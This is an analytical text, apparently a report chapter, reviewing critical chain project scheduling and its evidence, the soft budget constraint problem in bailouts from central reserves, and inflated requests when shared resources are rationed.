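Under critical chain scheduling, most tasks have no due date. A worker starts when her input arrives, concentrates on that task and hands it over as soon as she finishes. Without a due date, she can't put off the work until the deadline is near or hold finished work until the deadline arrives. Only the first task in each chain has a fixed start date, so that people don't start too many jobs at once.

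Workers report how many more days they need to finish a task, and APM recommends that they do so daily. This is more useful than reporting the percentage complete, because the last 10% of a task can take as long as the first 90%. Regular forecasts also give the next worker enough notice for a relay handover.

Some dates have to remain. Herroelen and colleagues mention suppliers' fixed delivery dates and advance bookings for staff and equipment that several projects share. A project has two schedules, one with buffers and one that tells people when to start. Herroelen and Leus think that workers who learn about both may slow down and let the work expand again.

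Pinto doubts that slow starts are always wasted time. A team using unfamiliar technology may produce little at first because it is still learning, so a planner who removes that time as padding will make the estimate too short. Pinto also thinks most managers who asked for people to work on only one project would be laughed at, since few companies have enough staff.

### Steering by the buffer

Without task dates, the manager judges progress by how quickly the project uses its buffer. TOCICO defines the *buffer burn rate* as

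share of the project buffer used ÷ share of the critical chain completed.

In the five-task plan with a 25-day buffer, suppose the first two tasks take a total of 30 days instead of 20. The project has used 40% of its buffer and completed 40% of the chain, so its burn rate is 1.0. If the third task takes 18 days, the project has used 72% of the buffer for 60% of the work, and the rate rises to 1.2. The rate for the third task alone was 1.6, so the overrun worsened recently.

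Managers plot these shares on a *fever chart* with three zones. A project is typically green when its burn rate is below 1, yellow when it is near 1 and red when it is higher, though managers set the exact boundaries. They leave a green project alone, plan a recovery for a yellow one and act on a red one. A simpler system divides the buffer into thirds and ignores progress, so it treats a ten-day loss on day 30 the same as a ten-day loss just before the finish, which matters much less.

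How serious a given burn rate is depends on the rule used to size the buffer. A project halfway through twenty independent tasks with a burn rate of 1.0 is 50 days late under the half-the-chain rule, which would happen by chance in only about one project in 15. Under the root-of-squares rule it is 22 days late, and about a third of projects would be at least that late. A manager who uses the root-of-squares rule with median estimates will therefore see many warnings that reflect ordinary bad luck.

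Patrick suggests comparing the remaining buffer with what the remaining work needs, and Herroelen and colleagues also favour recalculating the buffer as the project goes on. In the five-task example, seven days of buffer are left after the third task, but the root-of-squares rule gives 14 days for the last two tasks. The manager then knows both that something is wrong and how much time to recover.

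### When the critical chain shifts

A side chain that falls far enough behind may become the one that determines the finish date. Advocates generally advise against changing the critical chain unless the project buffer is in serious trouble, because a new chain would distract the team. Herroelen and colleagues report that Leach defends this advice with an analogy in which someone drops marbles through a funnel at a target and moves the funnel after every miss. The marbles scatter more widely than if the funnel had stayed still, because the person is reacting to chance.

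Herroelen and colleagues reply that a project task happens only once, unlike marble drops, which repeat the same process. A late task changes what the rest of the project can do, so the delay gives the planner useful information. In simulations by Herroelen and Leus, recalculating the schedule and the critical chain at every decision shortened projects significantly and improved forecasts of the end date.

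But the simulated workers could change plans without confusion or cost, so a real project would gain less. A planner could recalculate often but change people's priorities only when the change would save a worthwhile amount of time.

### Staggering several projects

When several projects share staff, people may switch between them and slow them all down. Critical chain planners therefore schedule the projects around the scarcest resource, called the *drum*. For a firm that maintains aircraft, this might be the avionics test team. Once the team has finished its last task on one aircraft, the firm starts work on the next. APM also advises firms adopting the method to freeze their lowest-priority projects, usually enough to cut the workload by at least a quarter.

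The planner adds two more kinds of buffer. A *capacity buffer* is a gap before the drum starts on a new project, so that a delay in the previous one doesn't immediately spread. A *drum buffer* is extra time between when other teams are due to deliver their work and when the drum needs it, so that the drum never waits for them. The capacity buffer can be expensive because it leaves the scarcest resource idle.

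Wilkens illustrates another drawback of staggering with two projects that each have one task needing the same scarce resource. Staggering the whole second project delays it by five days, whereas rescheduling only the conflicting task delays it by two. If an earlier task in the first project then runs five days late, rescheduling lets the second project use the resource first and finish on time. These examples leave out any time people lose by switching between projects, which is the main loss staggering is meant to prevent. Herroelen and Leus add that the scarcest resource is often hard to identify and can change with each new project.

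Planners who use all these buffers can easily count the same margin twice. Tian and Li (2025), in *Robust optimization for multi-project scheduling via the critical chain method*, avoid some of this double counting by leaving out a task's safety time when they calculate the feeding and project buffers if it has already gone into a drum buffer.

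## Evidence on whether critical chain scheduling works

Firms that adopt critical chain scheduling often report finishing projects much sooner. But they usually pool their safety margins, drop task due dates and run fewer projects at once, beginning in the same few months. Any of these changes could explain the gain, and so could new software or closer attention from senior managers.

### Simulations

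Herroelen and Leus ran one of the most thorough simulations, using 110 test projects with seven to 50 tasks each. They switched five features of the method on and off to create 32 versions, then ran each five times on every project. Projects were 4.45% shorter with a better scheduling algorithm than with a simple priority rule. Forcing the critical tasks to stay in sequence made projects longer, especially large ones. Holding back the first tasks until their scheduled start reduced the experiment's measure of unfinished work by only 2.69%, while the better algorithm reduced it by 8.76%.

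All 32 versions are forms of critical chain scheduling, so the experiment can't show whether the method beats ordinary scheduling. Its simulated workers also never waste a safety margin, so it can't test Goldratt's main argument for cutting estimates.

*Critical chain project management* (Grant and Gergely, 2012) reviews several other simulations that tested ways to refine the buffers. Tukel and colleagues found that planners could use smaller feeding buffers if they accounted for resource scarcity and project complexity. Hoel and Taylor concluded that planners don't need to add feeding buffers, because the slack in an ordinary schedule already serves the same purpose.

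*Using Games and Simulations to Overcome Two Obstacles* (Huang, 2011), a doctoral thesis supervised by Rong-Kwei Li in Taiwan, compared critical chain scheduling directly with PERT. It simulated three similar projects that shared ten engineers. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs with medium uncertainty, for PERT schedules in which every task starts as early as possible.

| Project | Average finish, PERT | Average finish, critical chain | Promised day, PERT | Promised day, critical chain | Promises kept, PERT | Promises kept, critical chain |
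|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87 | 87 | 97 | 100 | 84% | 89% |
| Second | 143 | 163 | 153 | 176 | 75% | 87% |
| Third | 171 | 206 | 181 | 214 | 80% | 80% |

Huang concludes that critical chain scheduling doesn't shorten the average project but produces more reliable dates. The second and third projects finished 20 and 35 days later under critical chain scheduling, because it staggers their starts. The dates were more reliable mainly because they were later. With PERT, the third project finished by day 190 in 90% of runs, so a PERT planner who had promised day 214 would have met that date more often than the critical chain planner did.

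The comparison puts critical chain scheduling at a disadvantage in one respect. The simulated engineers didn't switch between tasks, so staggering the projects delayed them without preventing any multitasking.

### Games with experienced managers

Huang also ran games with 30 teams of seven people from 25 companies. Each team managed three projects of 20 tasks and chose its own delivery dates. In the first game, engineers with several tasks had to switch between them every three days. The task times already included late starts and unreported early finishes. In the second game, engineers received one task at a time and followed fixed priorities between projects. A computer played the third game, with staggered projects and workers who never wasted a safety margin.

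| Game | Projects on time | Average finish of the three projects, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary management | 31% | 176, 219 and 261 |
| One task at a time, fixed priorities | 67% | 140, 203 and 245 |
| Staggered projects, no wasted margins | 100% | 108, 168 and 197 |

The share of projects finished on time more than doubled between the first two games, although nobody had cut an estimate or created a shared buffer. In the first game, multitasking added an average of 64 days to each team's tasks. Of the three teams that delivered everything on time, two lost no days to multitasking and the third lost seven.

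Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since every team played the games in the same order. The rules also made multitasking harmful by forcing engineers to switch between tasks. The third game is much weaker evidence because it assumes people stop wasting their margins, rather than testing whether a shared buffer would make them stop. Goldratt created both the original game and the software Huang used.

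### The Warner Robins aircraft depot

The best-documented field case is a US Air Force depot in Georgia that overhauls C-5 transport aircraft. INFORMS's *Warner Robins Air Logistics Center*, the citation for a prize the depot won in 2006, reports that an overhaul originally took 360 days. Lean methods, which remove wasted steps from a process, cut this to 250 days, and critical chain scheduling then cut it to 160. *Warner Robins Air Logistics Center Streamlines Aircraft Repair and Overhaul* (Srinivasan, Best and Chandrasekaran, 2007) reports that the depot introduced the method in eight months without additional resources.

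According to Grant and Gergely, the planners applied the usual halving rule and added feeding buffers to 120 side chains.

The depot also reduced the number of aircraft in work from 12 to seven while keeping the same number of technicians, as its C-5 production chief told Housman, in *C-5 team pushes planes to warfighters faster*. Each aircraft therefore had about 70% more technicians available to it. If aircraft arrive and leave at a steady rate, the average time in the depot is

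number of aircraft in work ÷ number finished per day.

If the depot finished the same number of aircraft per day, having seven in the depot instead of 12 would cut a 250-day overhaul to about 146 days, more than enough to account for the 160 days it achieved. The formula doesn't show which change came first, since faster overhauls also leave fewer aircraft in the depot. Either way, the shorter overhauls are not evidence that the depot finished more aircraft per year.

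The depot made other changes too. According to TOCICO's summary of a talk by Kenneth Percell, a senior manager there, shared pools of technicians replaced teams that worked only on their own tasks, so managers could send people to whichever task was using up the most buffer. Lean improvements also continued. Housman reports that one workshop found it easier to make certain engine-cowling parts than to repair them, in time to help an aircraft that left after a record 159 days.

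Comparing that record with the 250-day figure also overstates the improvement. The record beat the previous one by only 12 days, and it was set on a C-5B, which needs 34,000 hours of labour, compared with 52,000 for the older C-5A. A fair comparison would use the average time for each model.

The published figures vary slightly. Birdsong (2006), in *2006 Franz Edelman award goes to WR-ALC*, reports a fall from 13 aircraft to seven and a 33% cut in overhaul time, while the figure in TOCICO's summary is a fall from 13 to six. All of these accounts come from the depot, its partners or organizations that promote the methods it used.

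Even so, the depot probably gained something from the new system. Lean methods had taken about four years to save 110 days, and saving the next 90 took much less time. The depot's C-130 line would be a useful comparison because it still used the critical path method when the C-5 line changed over, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *C-130 Hercules begins critical chain project management journey*. If C-130 overhauls also became much faster in 2005, critical chain scheduling would deserve less of the credit.

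### Other field cases

Grant and Gergely describe one other detailed case, a maintenance shutdown at an Italian refinery's power plant. Bevilacqua and colleagues compared this shutdown, which used critical chain scheduling, with a similar one the year before that used the critical path method. With critical chain scheduling, tasks were considerably shorter, the completion date was more reliable and the schedule needed fewer changes. But there was only one shutdown of each kind, and the staff had the previous year's experience to draw on.

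Most other reports of success are much shorter. Huang reproduces a list from Realization Technologies, which sells critical chain software. In one entry, a transformer repair business in Halle completed 42 projects in 2007, 68% of them on time, and 54 in 2008, 83% of them on time. The list has no information on whether the business hired more people or received easier work.

According to a TOCICO summary of a talk about BAE's fighter maintenance, about 60% of projects overran before the change, and on-target performance then rose from "just over 50%" to virtually 100%. If 60% of projects overran, only 40% were on time, so the two starting figures must measure different things or one of them is wrong.

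Lechler, Ronen and Stohr (2005) report in *Critical Chain: A New Project Management Paradigm or Old Wine in New Bottles?* that a number of firms could not make critical chain scheduling work. Users complained about managing the buffers and said it was difficult to get managers to accept estimates without safety margins. The article doesn't include the number of firms that tried the method, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

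### What the reviews found

Grant and Gergely searched for peer-reviewed articles published between 1997 and 2009 and found 38. Only two, on Warner Robins and the Italian refinery, examined a real implementation in detail. Both made before-and-after comparisons, and Grant and Gergely mention no control group that kept its old methods over the same period. Both also concern large maintenance operations, which resemble factory work more than software development or research does.

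Researchers have published much more since then, but most studies still use modelling and simulation, according to a review of 62 studies from 2014 to 2025 (Martins, Benetti and colleagues, 2025, *Systematic Review on the Use of CCPM in Project Management*). The reviewers call for more studies of real service firms and of manufacturers that design each product to order.

Some studies of real organizations don't measure the main outcome, whether projects finish sooner. Cooper Ordoñez, Vanhoucke and colleagues (*A Study of the Critical Chain Project Management Method*, 2019) concluded from a case study and a statistical model that the method improves time estimates and makes critical resources easier to allocate, but a firm could get both benefits without finishing its projects any faster.

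The number of publications on critical chain scheduling doesn't show how strong the evidence is. *A bibliometric review of critical chain project management in construction* (Bachwani, Malek and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,799 documents from 2000 to 2022, but its list of the most cited authors starts with entrepreneurship researchers, so the search evidently picked up a lot of unrelated work.

### Pooled margins or fewer projects

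Raz, Barnes and Dvir (2003) objected that advocates had no scientific evidence that everyone pads estimates or that work then expands to fill them, which are two of the advocates' main assumptions. They also asked why a worker who pads her first estimate would give an honest figure for the time remaining. Lechler and colleagues are more sympathetic to the method, but agree that nobody has proved that late starts and Parkinson's law strongly affect project length.

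The sceptics are right to doubt these assumptions, because little of the evidence on wasted time comes from professional projects. But critical chain scheduling could still work even if the assumptions are false. A firm that stops its engineers from working on ten tasks at once will finish individual projects faster, even if nobody has padded an estimate.

Pooling margins mainly affects the delivery date a planner can promise. In Huang's simulation of a single project, the plan lasts 133 days with a safe estimate for every task and 100 days with critical chain scheduling, so the planner can promise delivery 33 days earlier. The work takes 87 days on average under the critical chain plan, and also under PERT if tasks start as early as possible. Pooling therefore makes the project finish earlier only if workers would otherwise have wasted their local margins.

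Running fewer projects at once shortens the work directly, and a firm can do it without shared buffers. At one organization Lechler and colleagues studied, people had 15 to 20 tasks each before managers began using weekly meetings to reduce multitasking. Several organizations in their case studies used such meetings to cut each person's load to about four or five tasks. Lechler and colleagues recommend this practice even to firms that don't adopt the rest of critical chain scheduling.

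A firm can go too far in reducing the number of projects per engineer. Lechler and colleagues cite an earlier study of product development that put the best number at two, because an engineer with only one project has nothing to do when it stalls.

Cohen, Mandelbaum and Shtub (2004) compared buffer management with other ways of managing multiple projects, including a rule that keeps the number of open projects constant. Grant and Gergely report that some of the alternatives did as well as buffer management and sometimes better. Together with Huang's games and the Warner Robins figures, this suggests that much of the reported gain in speed comes from limiting open work, though the evidence is too weak to estimate a percentage.

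Advocates could reply that the parts of critical chain scheduling depend on each other. A manager who has promised ten customers an early start will find it hard to hold back nine of their projects, and a visible buffer may give her the confidence to wait. Trietsch argued that most of the ideas were old but credited Goldratt with combining several that work well together. Possibly the cap on open projects produces most of the benefit, and the buffers help people keep to it.

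### Why success stories are easy to find

Suppose 200 firms adopt a method that has no effect. Each firm's share of projects delivered on time still changes from one year to the next, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If only firms that improve by more than ten points publish their results, there will be about 32 success stories, with an average improvement of 15 points, the same as at the repair business in Halle.

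Firms also tend to look for a new method after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. This can't easily explain a change as large as the one at Warner Robins, but it could explain many of the smaller ones.

Vendors have a reason to publicize successes and are unlikely to write about customers who soon gave up on the method. The main Warner Robins paper has three authors, one of whom worked for Realization Technologies, which supplied the depot's software. Nine of the 38 articles in Grant and Gergely's review had at least one author with a commercial affiliation. These affiliations don't make the figures wrong, and outsiders often need a company's help to get its data.

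### A trial that would separate the causes

A large company could test the method by dividing its sites at random into four groups. The first would change nothing. The second would move its task margins into project buffers but start new projects as before. The third would keep its task margins but limit the number of open projects. The fourth would make both changes. Every site should get the same amount of training and management attention, and none should hire extra staff.

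The researchers would need to measure time from the customer's request, not just from the start of work. A customer who waits 90 days for a project to start and 160 days for the work is no better off than one whose project starts at once and takes 250 days. This matters less at Warner Robins, because an aircraft can often keep flying until the depot is ready for it.

They should also record how long it takes to finish 90% of projects, since any site can keep more promises by promising later dates. Other useful measures are the number of projects completed per month, the quality of the work and the total margin in each plan. An independent team should publish the results whatever they are.

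To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in on-time delivery from 65% to 80%, the trial would need about 270 projects if they were all independent. Projects at the same site tend to succeed or fail together, so with ten projects per site and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the trial would need just over 50 sites. Testing whether buffers work better alongside a cap on open projects would take about four times as many, unless the combined effect were very large.

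## Bailouts from a central reserve and the soft budget constraint

A late task in a critical chain project automatically draws on the shared buffer, but a unit that runs out of money or computing time usually has to ask the centre for more, and the centre decides whether to provide it. If the unit is sure the centre will agree, it has little reason to stay within its budget.

### Kornai's state firms

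The Hungarian economist János Kornai described this problem in his 1979 and 1980 work on socialist economies. When state firms lost money, the state kept them from bankruptcy with subsidies, credit and price supports. Their managers knew this and largely ignored profit. Kornai called such a firm's spending limit a *soft budget constraint*, meaning a limit that a unit expects its funder to relax if it overspends. Market economies have the problem too. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) gives the example of the US government's rescue of savings and loan institutions.

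The expectation of a rescue does more damage than the rescue itself. Kornai, Maskin and Roland argue in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003) that the problem exists only when organizations expect a rescue and behave differently because of it. An unforeseen rescue can't have caused the overspending before it, although other units may then come to expect one too. A unit that expects a rescue can overspend for years and, with luck, never need one, so the number of rescues is a poor measure of the problem.

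A unit that expects help also has less reason to keep its own margin. An organization that pools its margins wants this, but it loses part of the saving if the unit also starts to spend more. In the example with ten AI units, a shared reserve of 104 hours has a 95% chance of covering everyone. Suppose each unit counts on the reserve and takes on low-value work that raises its average use by 10%. Expected use rises from 1,000 hours a month to 1,100, so an average month almost empties the reserve, and its chance of covering everyone falls to about 53%. If average use rose by 22.5%, the organization would need as many hours in total as when every unit held its own margin.

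### Who rescues, and why

Kornai, Maskin and Roland describe several motives for a rescue. A bank may lend more to a failing firm because it hopes to recover part of an earlier loan. A government may fear unemployment or the loss of votes, or worry that one failure will bring down other firms. Officials who approved a project may want to hide their mistake, and some rescues are corrupt.

Simulations by Wildasin (1997), in *Externalities and Bailouts*, suggest that larger localities find it easier to obtain a bailout. In that model, a locality gets help by providing too little of a service that its neighbours also depend on, until the central government pays for it. A unit can therefore exploit a soft budget constraint without overspending. Political influence may matter as well as size. Fink and Stratmann (2011), in *Institutionalized Bailouts and Fiscal Policy*, use differences in German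 states' political influence per citizen to identify which states have softer budget constraints.

### Why a sensible funder can't refuse

Even an honest funder with no political worries may be unable to refuse a bailout. Dewatripont and Maskin's *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) explains why with a model of fast and slow projects. A fast project costs 1 and finishes in one period. A slow one earns nothing in the first period and needs another 1 to finish. The project's leader knows which kind it is, but the funder finds out only after spending the first 1. The leader benefits from a finished project, through reputation or experience, and is worse off if the funder stops it halfway.

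Suppose a fast project returns 1.4 and a finished slow project returns 1.5.

| Project | Funder's gain or loss | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | +0.4 | Gains |
| Slow, funder refuses more money | −1.0 | Loses |
| Slow, funder pays again | −0.5 | Gains |

A slow project is not worth starting, because it costs 2 and returns 1.5. But once the funder has spent the first 1, it can't get that money back, and spending another 1 will bring in 1.5, so paying again is the better choice. Project leaders propose slow projects because they expect the funder to pay twice.

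If six leaders have fast projects and four have slow ones, the funder gains 2.4 on the fast projects and loses 2.0 on the slow ones, a profit of 0.4. If everyone were certain that the funder would refuse a bailout, the four slow projects would never start and it would earn 2.4. The funder does worst if it threatens to refuse, is not believed and then carries out the threat, because it loses the full 1 on each slow project and 1.6 overall.

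A funder that expects many more rounds of proposals might accept losing 2.0 in one round by refusing a bailout, because if that convinces everybody that it will keep refusing, it gains 2.0 in every later round. A funder that deals with each leader only once has no such reason to be strict. Maskin and Xu point out that refusing is even harder for a government that also cares about employment, because a rescue would save jobs.

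Workers may hide early finishes for a similar reason, since their manager can't credibly promise not to tighten the next deadline. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

### How dispersed funding makes refusal credible

Dewatripont and Maskin then split the money between two funders, each with only 1 to spend. The original funder can't pay twice, so the leader of a slow project has to find a new lender. This can make a rescue impossible, because the outcome depends on how carefully the original funder supervises the project, and a new lender can't observe that supervision.

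Suppose a finished slow project is worth 4 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that the original funder must spend 2.67 × *p*² on supervision to achieve a success probability of *p*. A single funder who pays for everything does best at *p* = 0.75, where it expects to receive 3, spends 1.5 on supervision and keeps 1.5, as in the example.

A new lender who expects a 75% chance of success will ask for 1.33 of the 4 that a success returns, which repays the loan on average. The original funder then keeps only 2.67 from a success, so it supervises less and the chance of success falls to 50%. A lender who foresees this asks for 2, which lowers the chance to 37.5%. The lender's demand keeps rising until it would take the whole 4, leaving the original funder no reason to supervise. No terms work for both, so the project stops. Leaders of slow projects know this in advance and don't apply.

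In the general model, a success is worth *R*, and a single funder supervises until the marginal cost of raising *p* equals *R*. With an outside lender, the first funder stops when that cost equals *R* − 1/*p*. Supervision is therefore always weaker with two funders, but the slow project still gets its money unless its return after supervision costs drops below the 1 that the lender must put in.

Having several funders is only one way to reach this result. Dewatripont and Maskin remark that the centre has a soft budget constraint because it has too much money readily available, and a large bank that has already lent everything may be unable to help either. This is a problem for anyone designing a pooled reserve, which exists to have money available when a unit asks. A larger reserve protects better against bad luck, but it also makes it harder for the centre to refuse a request by saying the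 money has run out.

### The good projects that dispersed funding loses

Some excellent projects also take a long time. Dewatripont and Maskin add a project that needs funding of 1 in each of two periods and returns more than 2. After one period, funders can't distinguish it from a project that is merely slow. If they refuse to continue unfinished projects, capable leaders will choose quick, modest projects.

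Suppose that 90 of 100 leaders are capable, and each of these can choose a quick project that gains 0.4 or a long one that costs 2 and returns 3. The other ten have only slow projects. With small funders, the capable leaders choose quick projects and gain 36 in total. With a centre that can pay twice, they choose long projects and gain 90. Even if the centre lost all 20 that it spent on the other ten, the net gain would be 70. Under this pessimistic assumption, the centre does better than small funders whenever more than about 77% of the leaders are capable.

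The bad outcome can persist even if almost everyone is capable. Small funders believe that any unfinished project is probably a poor one, so capable leaders avoid long projects, which makes the belief correct. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest this might help explain why British and American companies seemed more focused on short-term returns than German and Japanese ones, though they call their model "highly stylized".

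An organization that does exploratory work should therefore be careful about copying the discipline of small funders. A research group may need three failed attempts before a good result, and after the second failure it looks just like a group that is wasting money.

### Evidence from Swedish and Swiss public debt

Sweden provides some of the best data on whether expecting a bailout changes behaviour. Between 1979 and 1992, its central government gave local governments 1,408 discretionary transfers, about 100 a year. *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2010) estimated that moving from a hard to a soft budget constraint raised a local government's debt by more than 20% on average, or about 3.5% of total personal income.

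Nobody recorded what local politicians expected, so the study inferred it partly from how often neighbouring municipalities had received these grants. A neighbour's grant adds no money to a town's own accounts, but the town's politicians can learn from it how generous the centre is. The method would overstate the effect if neighbours shared misfortunes. For example, when a region's main industry declines, one town may receive a grant while the next borrows to replace lost taxes, without expecting help.

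The estimate depends heavily on how expectations of a bailout are measured. An earlier study, *An Empirical Approach for Evaluating Soft Budget Constraints* (Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg, 2003), examined 286 local governments and 1,697 bailouts between 1974 and 1992. When expectations were inferred from a municipality's own past bailouts, certainty of a bailout raised debt by 6–10% compared with no chance of one. When they were inferred from neighbours' bailouts, the effect was roughly four times as large. A municipality whose expected chance of a bailout rose only from 20% to 40% would presumably have increased its debt by much less. The two studies cover many of the same bailouts, so they don't confirm each other independently.

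In July 2003, the Swiss Supreme Court ruled that the canton of Valais was not liable for the debts of Leukerbad, a municipality that couldn't pay them. The ruling made it credible that a canton would refuse a bailout. *Sovereign Bond Market Reactions to No-Bailout Clauses and Fiscal Rules* (Feld, Kalb and colleagues, 2017) found that it reduced the extra interest investors charged cantons by about 0.26 percentage points, or 2.6 million francs a year on a billion francs of debt. Before the ruling, cantons paid more interest when their municipalities were in financial trouble, but afterwards they no longer did.

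So the cantons had been paying higher interest because investors thought they might rescue municipalities. This is good evidence that a promise to refuse bailouts costs money when investors doubt it. But the evidence comes from bond prices, and the interest savings don't show whether Swiss municipalities became more careful, which the theory predicts and a manager of a central reserve would most want to know.

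### When a rescue is worth paying for

If a central reserve never covered overruns, units would soon learn that it didn't protect them and rebuild their local margins. The organization would then hold both those margins and the reserve. Some overruns are also bad luck, and refusing to cover them punishes people for something they couldn't have prevented.

In the example with fast and slow projects, suppose some leaders don't know beforehand that their project will be slow. The threat of refusal can't deter them, so a strict funder loses 1 on each of their projects when it could have lost 0.5 by paying. With four slow projects, a funder that always pays loses 2.0. If three of the four leaders knew, strict refusal prevents those three projects and the funder loses 1.0 on the fourth. If only one knew, it loses 3.0. Refusal is therefore better only if leaders could have foreseen more than half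 of the slow projects. The threshold is higher if stopping a project also harms other units that depend on it.

A funder would ideally cover only bad luck, but it is hard to tell bad luck from bad management afterwards. In 1999 the Swedish government invited municipalities in financial difficulty to apply for special grants. A committee looked for problems outside local politicians' control, such as population change and low employment, and turned down 23 of 59 applicants. But *Assist or desist?* (Dietrichson and Ellegård, 2015) found no significant difference between the admitted and rejected municipalities in cost structure, debt or population change. Projected revenue seems to have mattered most for admission, and poor revenue prospects can result from either misfortune or bad management.

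An organization can make bailout decisions easier by agreeing in advance on some causes of shortfalls that the reserve will cover. The centre can check whether a supplier has raised its prices for everyone without judging anybody's conduct, but it can't check a unit's report that its task was harder than expected in the same way.

### Fixed rules

The obvious remedy, a rule that forbids rescues or penalizes overspending, can backfire, as Dovis and Kirpalani (2020) show in *Fiscal Rules, Bailouts, and Reputation in Federal Governments*. In their model, local governments don't know whether the central government will enforce penalties. The rule lowers their debt if the central government has a strong reputation, but if its reputation is weak, they borrow more than they would without the rule.

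The reason is that a local government that breaks a rule and escapes the penalty learns that it can probably expect a rescue later as well. Without the rule, it would have remained unsure and so would have borrowed less. A weak central government may adopt a strict rule anyway, because not adopting one would reveal its weakness. A strict rule is therefore poor evidence that the central government will enforce it.

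Sweden's Balanced Budget Act illustrates the difficulty. From 2000, it required municipalities to balance their budgets each year and make up any deficit within three years, but it carried no sanctions. The government announced its special grants a few months before the law took effect because it foresaw that many municipalities would have trouble complying. Rules can still work where people believe them. Feld and colleagues found that strong and credible balanced-budget rules in Switzerland also reduced the interest that cantons paid.

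### Partial cover

The centre can instead pay only part of an overrun. If it covers 80% of extra spending, a unit will keep spending until another dollar is worth only 20 cents to it. If it covers half, the unit will stop at 50 cents. But a unit that overspends through bad luck will also have to find half of the money.

Partial cover is less useful when a unit has nothing left to contribute. Suppose the leader of a slow project was meant to provide half of the second 1 but can't. If the centre pays the whole amount, it still gets 1.5 back, so it has the same reason to bail out the project as before. Partial cover works better if the unit pays its share at the start, as a deposit that the centre returns if the project stays within budget. But the unit then needs spare money from the start, so part of the margin is local again.

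### Loss of autonomy after a rescue

A funder can also pay in full but make the rescue unpleasant for the project's leader. In the fast and slow model, leaders propose slow projects because they benefit from finishing them. If a leader lost control of a project when it was rescued, and that loss outweighed the benefit, she would not propose a slow one. The funder could still rescue any slow project that did start and collect its 1.5, so it would never have to refuse a rescue and regret it.

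The Swedish grants worked partly in this way. The government agreed on specific cuts with each of the 36 admitted municipalities, which also had to balance their budgets by the end of 2002. It paid nothing until a municipality had started making its cuts. The grants averaged 4% of a municipality's annual costs. All 36 municipalities met the conditions, two of them a year late.

Dietrichson and Ellegård followed these municipalities for about ten years and compared each with a weighted average of others that had a similar history. The rescued municipalities' net revenues (revenues minus costs) were significantly higher than the comparison group's in many of the later years. The evidence of lower costs was weaker, because it came from about a third of the municipalities and the average effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded neighbours from the comparison.

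The rescue evidently did not make these municipalities careless, a much better result than the earlier studies found for grants without conditions. The conditions are a plausible explanation, but not the only one. The central government became far more sparing with discretionary grants after 1993, so municipalities may not have expected another one. Twenty-three of the 36 also received help from a separate programme for insolvent housing companies. The municipalities that applied for the grants may also have been unusually willing to reform.

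Penalties can also fail for the same reason as refusals. Dewatripont and Maskin note that a threat to punish the leader of a slow project isn't very credible if the funder needs that person to finish it. To make the threat credible, the centre needs someone else who can take over. If the penalty is severe, a unit may hide its problems until it needs a much larger rescue, or ask for a bigger budget at the start.

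### Release by a separate authority

A body other than the one that approved the project could decide who gets money from the reserve, as often happens in large projects. This removes one motive for a rescue, because the people deciding have no mistake of their own to hide. It doesn't solve the commitment problem by itself, because a separate authority that wants the best return on its next unit of money will still pay for the slow project.

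The reserve committee therefore needs different instructions from the original funder's. The Swiss court could refuse because it was deciding who was legally liable, not whether further spending would earn a return. An organization could similarly tell its reserve committee to cover only certain causes of overruns, regardless of the return on a rescue. The committee would then reject some worthwhile requests, so senior managers would have to resist overruling it each time.

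Competition for the money can also give the committee a good reason to refuse a rescue. If another unit can turn the same 1 into 1.8, the committee loses 0.3 by rescuing the slow project instead. But this works only when good requests exceed the reserve. The ten AI units' reserve is nearly always large enough, so a unit that overspends in an ordinary month would rarely have to compete with anyone.

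## Inflated requests when a shared stock is rationed

Competition for a scarce reserve makes it easier for the centre to refuse a rescue, but it also gives units a reason to ask for more than they need. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, identify such inflated requests as one of four causes of the *bullwhip effect*, in which orders vary more than sales and the swings grow from shop to wholesaler to factory. The other three are forecasting from recent demand, ordering in batches and changing prices.

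### Asking for 90 to get 60

Two units each need 60 hours of computing time, but the centre has only 100. If the centre divides the hours in proportion to requests, each unit gets 50 when both ask for what they need. If one unit asks for 90 instead, it gets 100 × 90/150 = 60 hours, which is all it needs, and the other gets 40.

The other unit can then get its own 60 hours by asking for 135, and the first can respond by asking for about 203. If there is no penalty for asking for more, the requests keep rising. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, point out that a game with this rule may have no Nash equilibrium, meaning no set of requests that every unit would keep given what the others ask. Any request above a unit's real need then makes sense, however large. If both units stop at the same figure, each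 gets 50 hours, the same as with honest requests, but the centre no longer knows what either unit needs.

In Lee and colleagues' model, retailers order before they know how much the factory will produce, and they pay for stock they can't sell. This keeps their orders finite, but they still order more than they would if supply were unlimited.

Suppose each of the two units sees a 50% chance that the centre has only 100 hours and a 50% chance that it can meet any request. A missing hour costs a unit four times as much as an unneeded one. If both ask for *x*, one more requested hour brings 25/*x* of an hour in a shortage and one unneeded hour otherwise. They stop where

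0.5 × 4 × 25/*x* = 0.5 × 1,

so each asks for 100. If the chance of a shortage were below 37.5%, they would ask for 60. They would also ask for 60 if the centre doubled the cost of holding unneeded hours.

Units therefore request what they need in quiet periods and more than they need in busy ones, which makes the swings in requests larger. If ten AI units all fear a shortage in the same month, their requests will rise together even if their needs haven't changed. A centre that sizes its reserve from past requests will then hold too much.

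### Rules that reward honest requests

The centre can instead use a linear rule, which takes the same number of hours off each request, or a uniform rule, which gives every unit an equal share. Under the uniform rule, a unit that asks for less than an equal share gets only what it asked for, and the others divide the rest. The table shows how 100 hours would be split. Its last row comes from an article by ZLC, a logistics institute in Zaragoza.

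| Requests | Proportional | Linear | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 90 and 60 | 60 and 40 | 65 and 35 | 50 and 50 |
| 80 and 40 | 67 and 33 | 70 and 30 | 60 and 40 |

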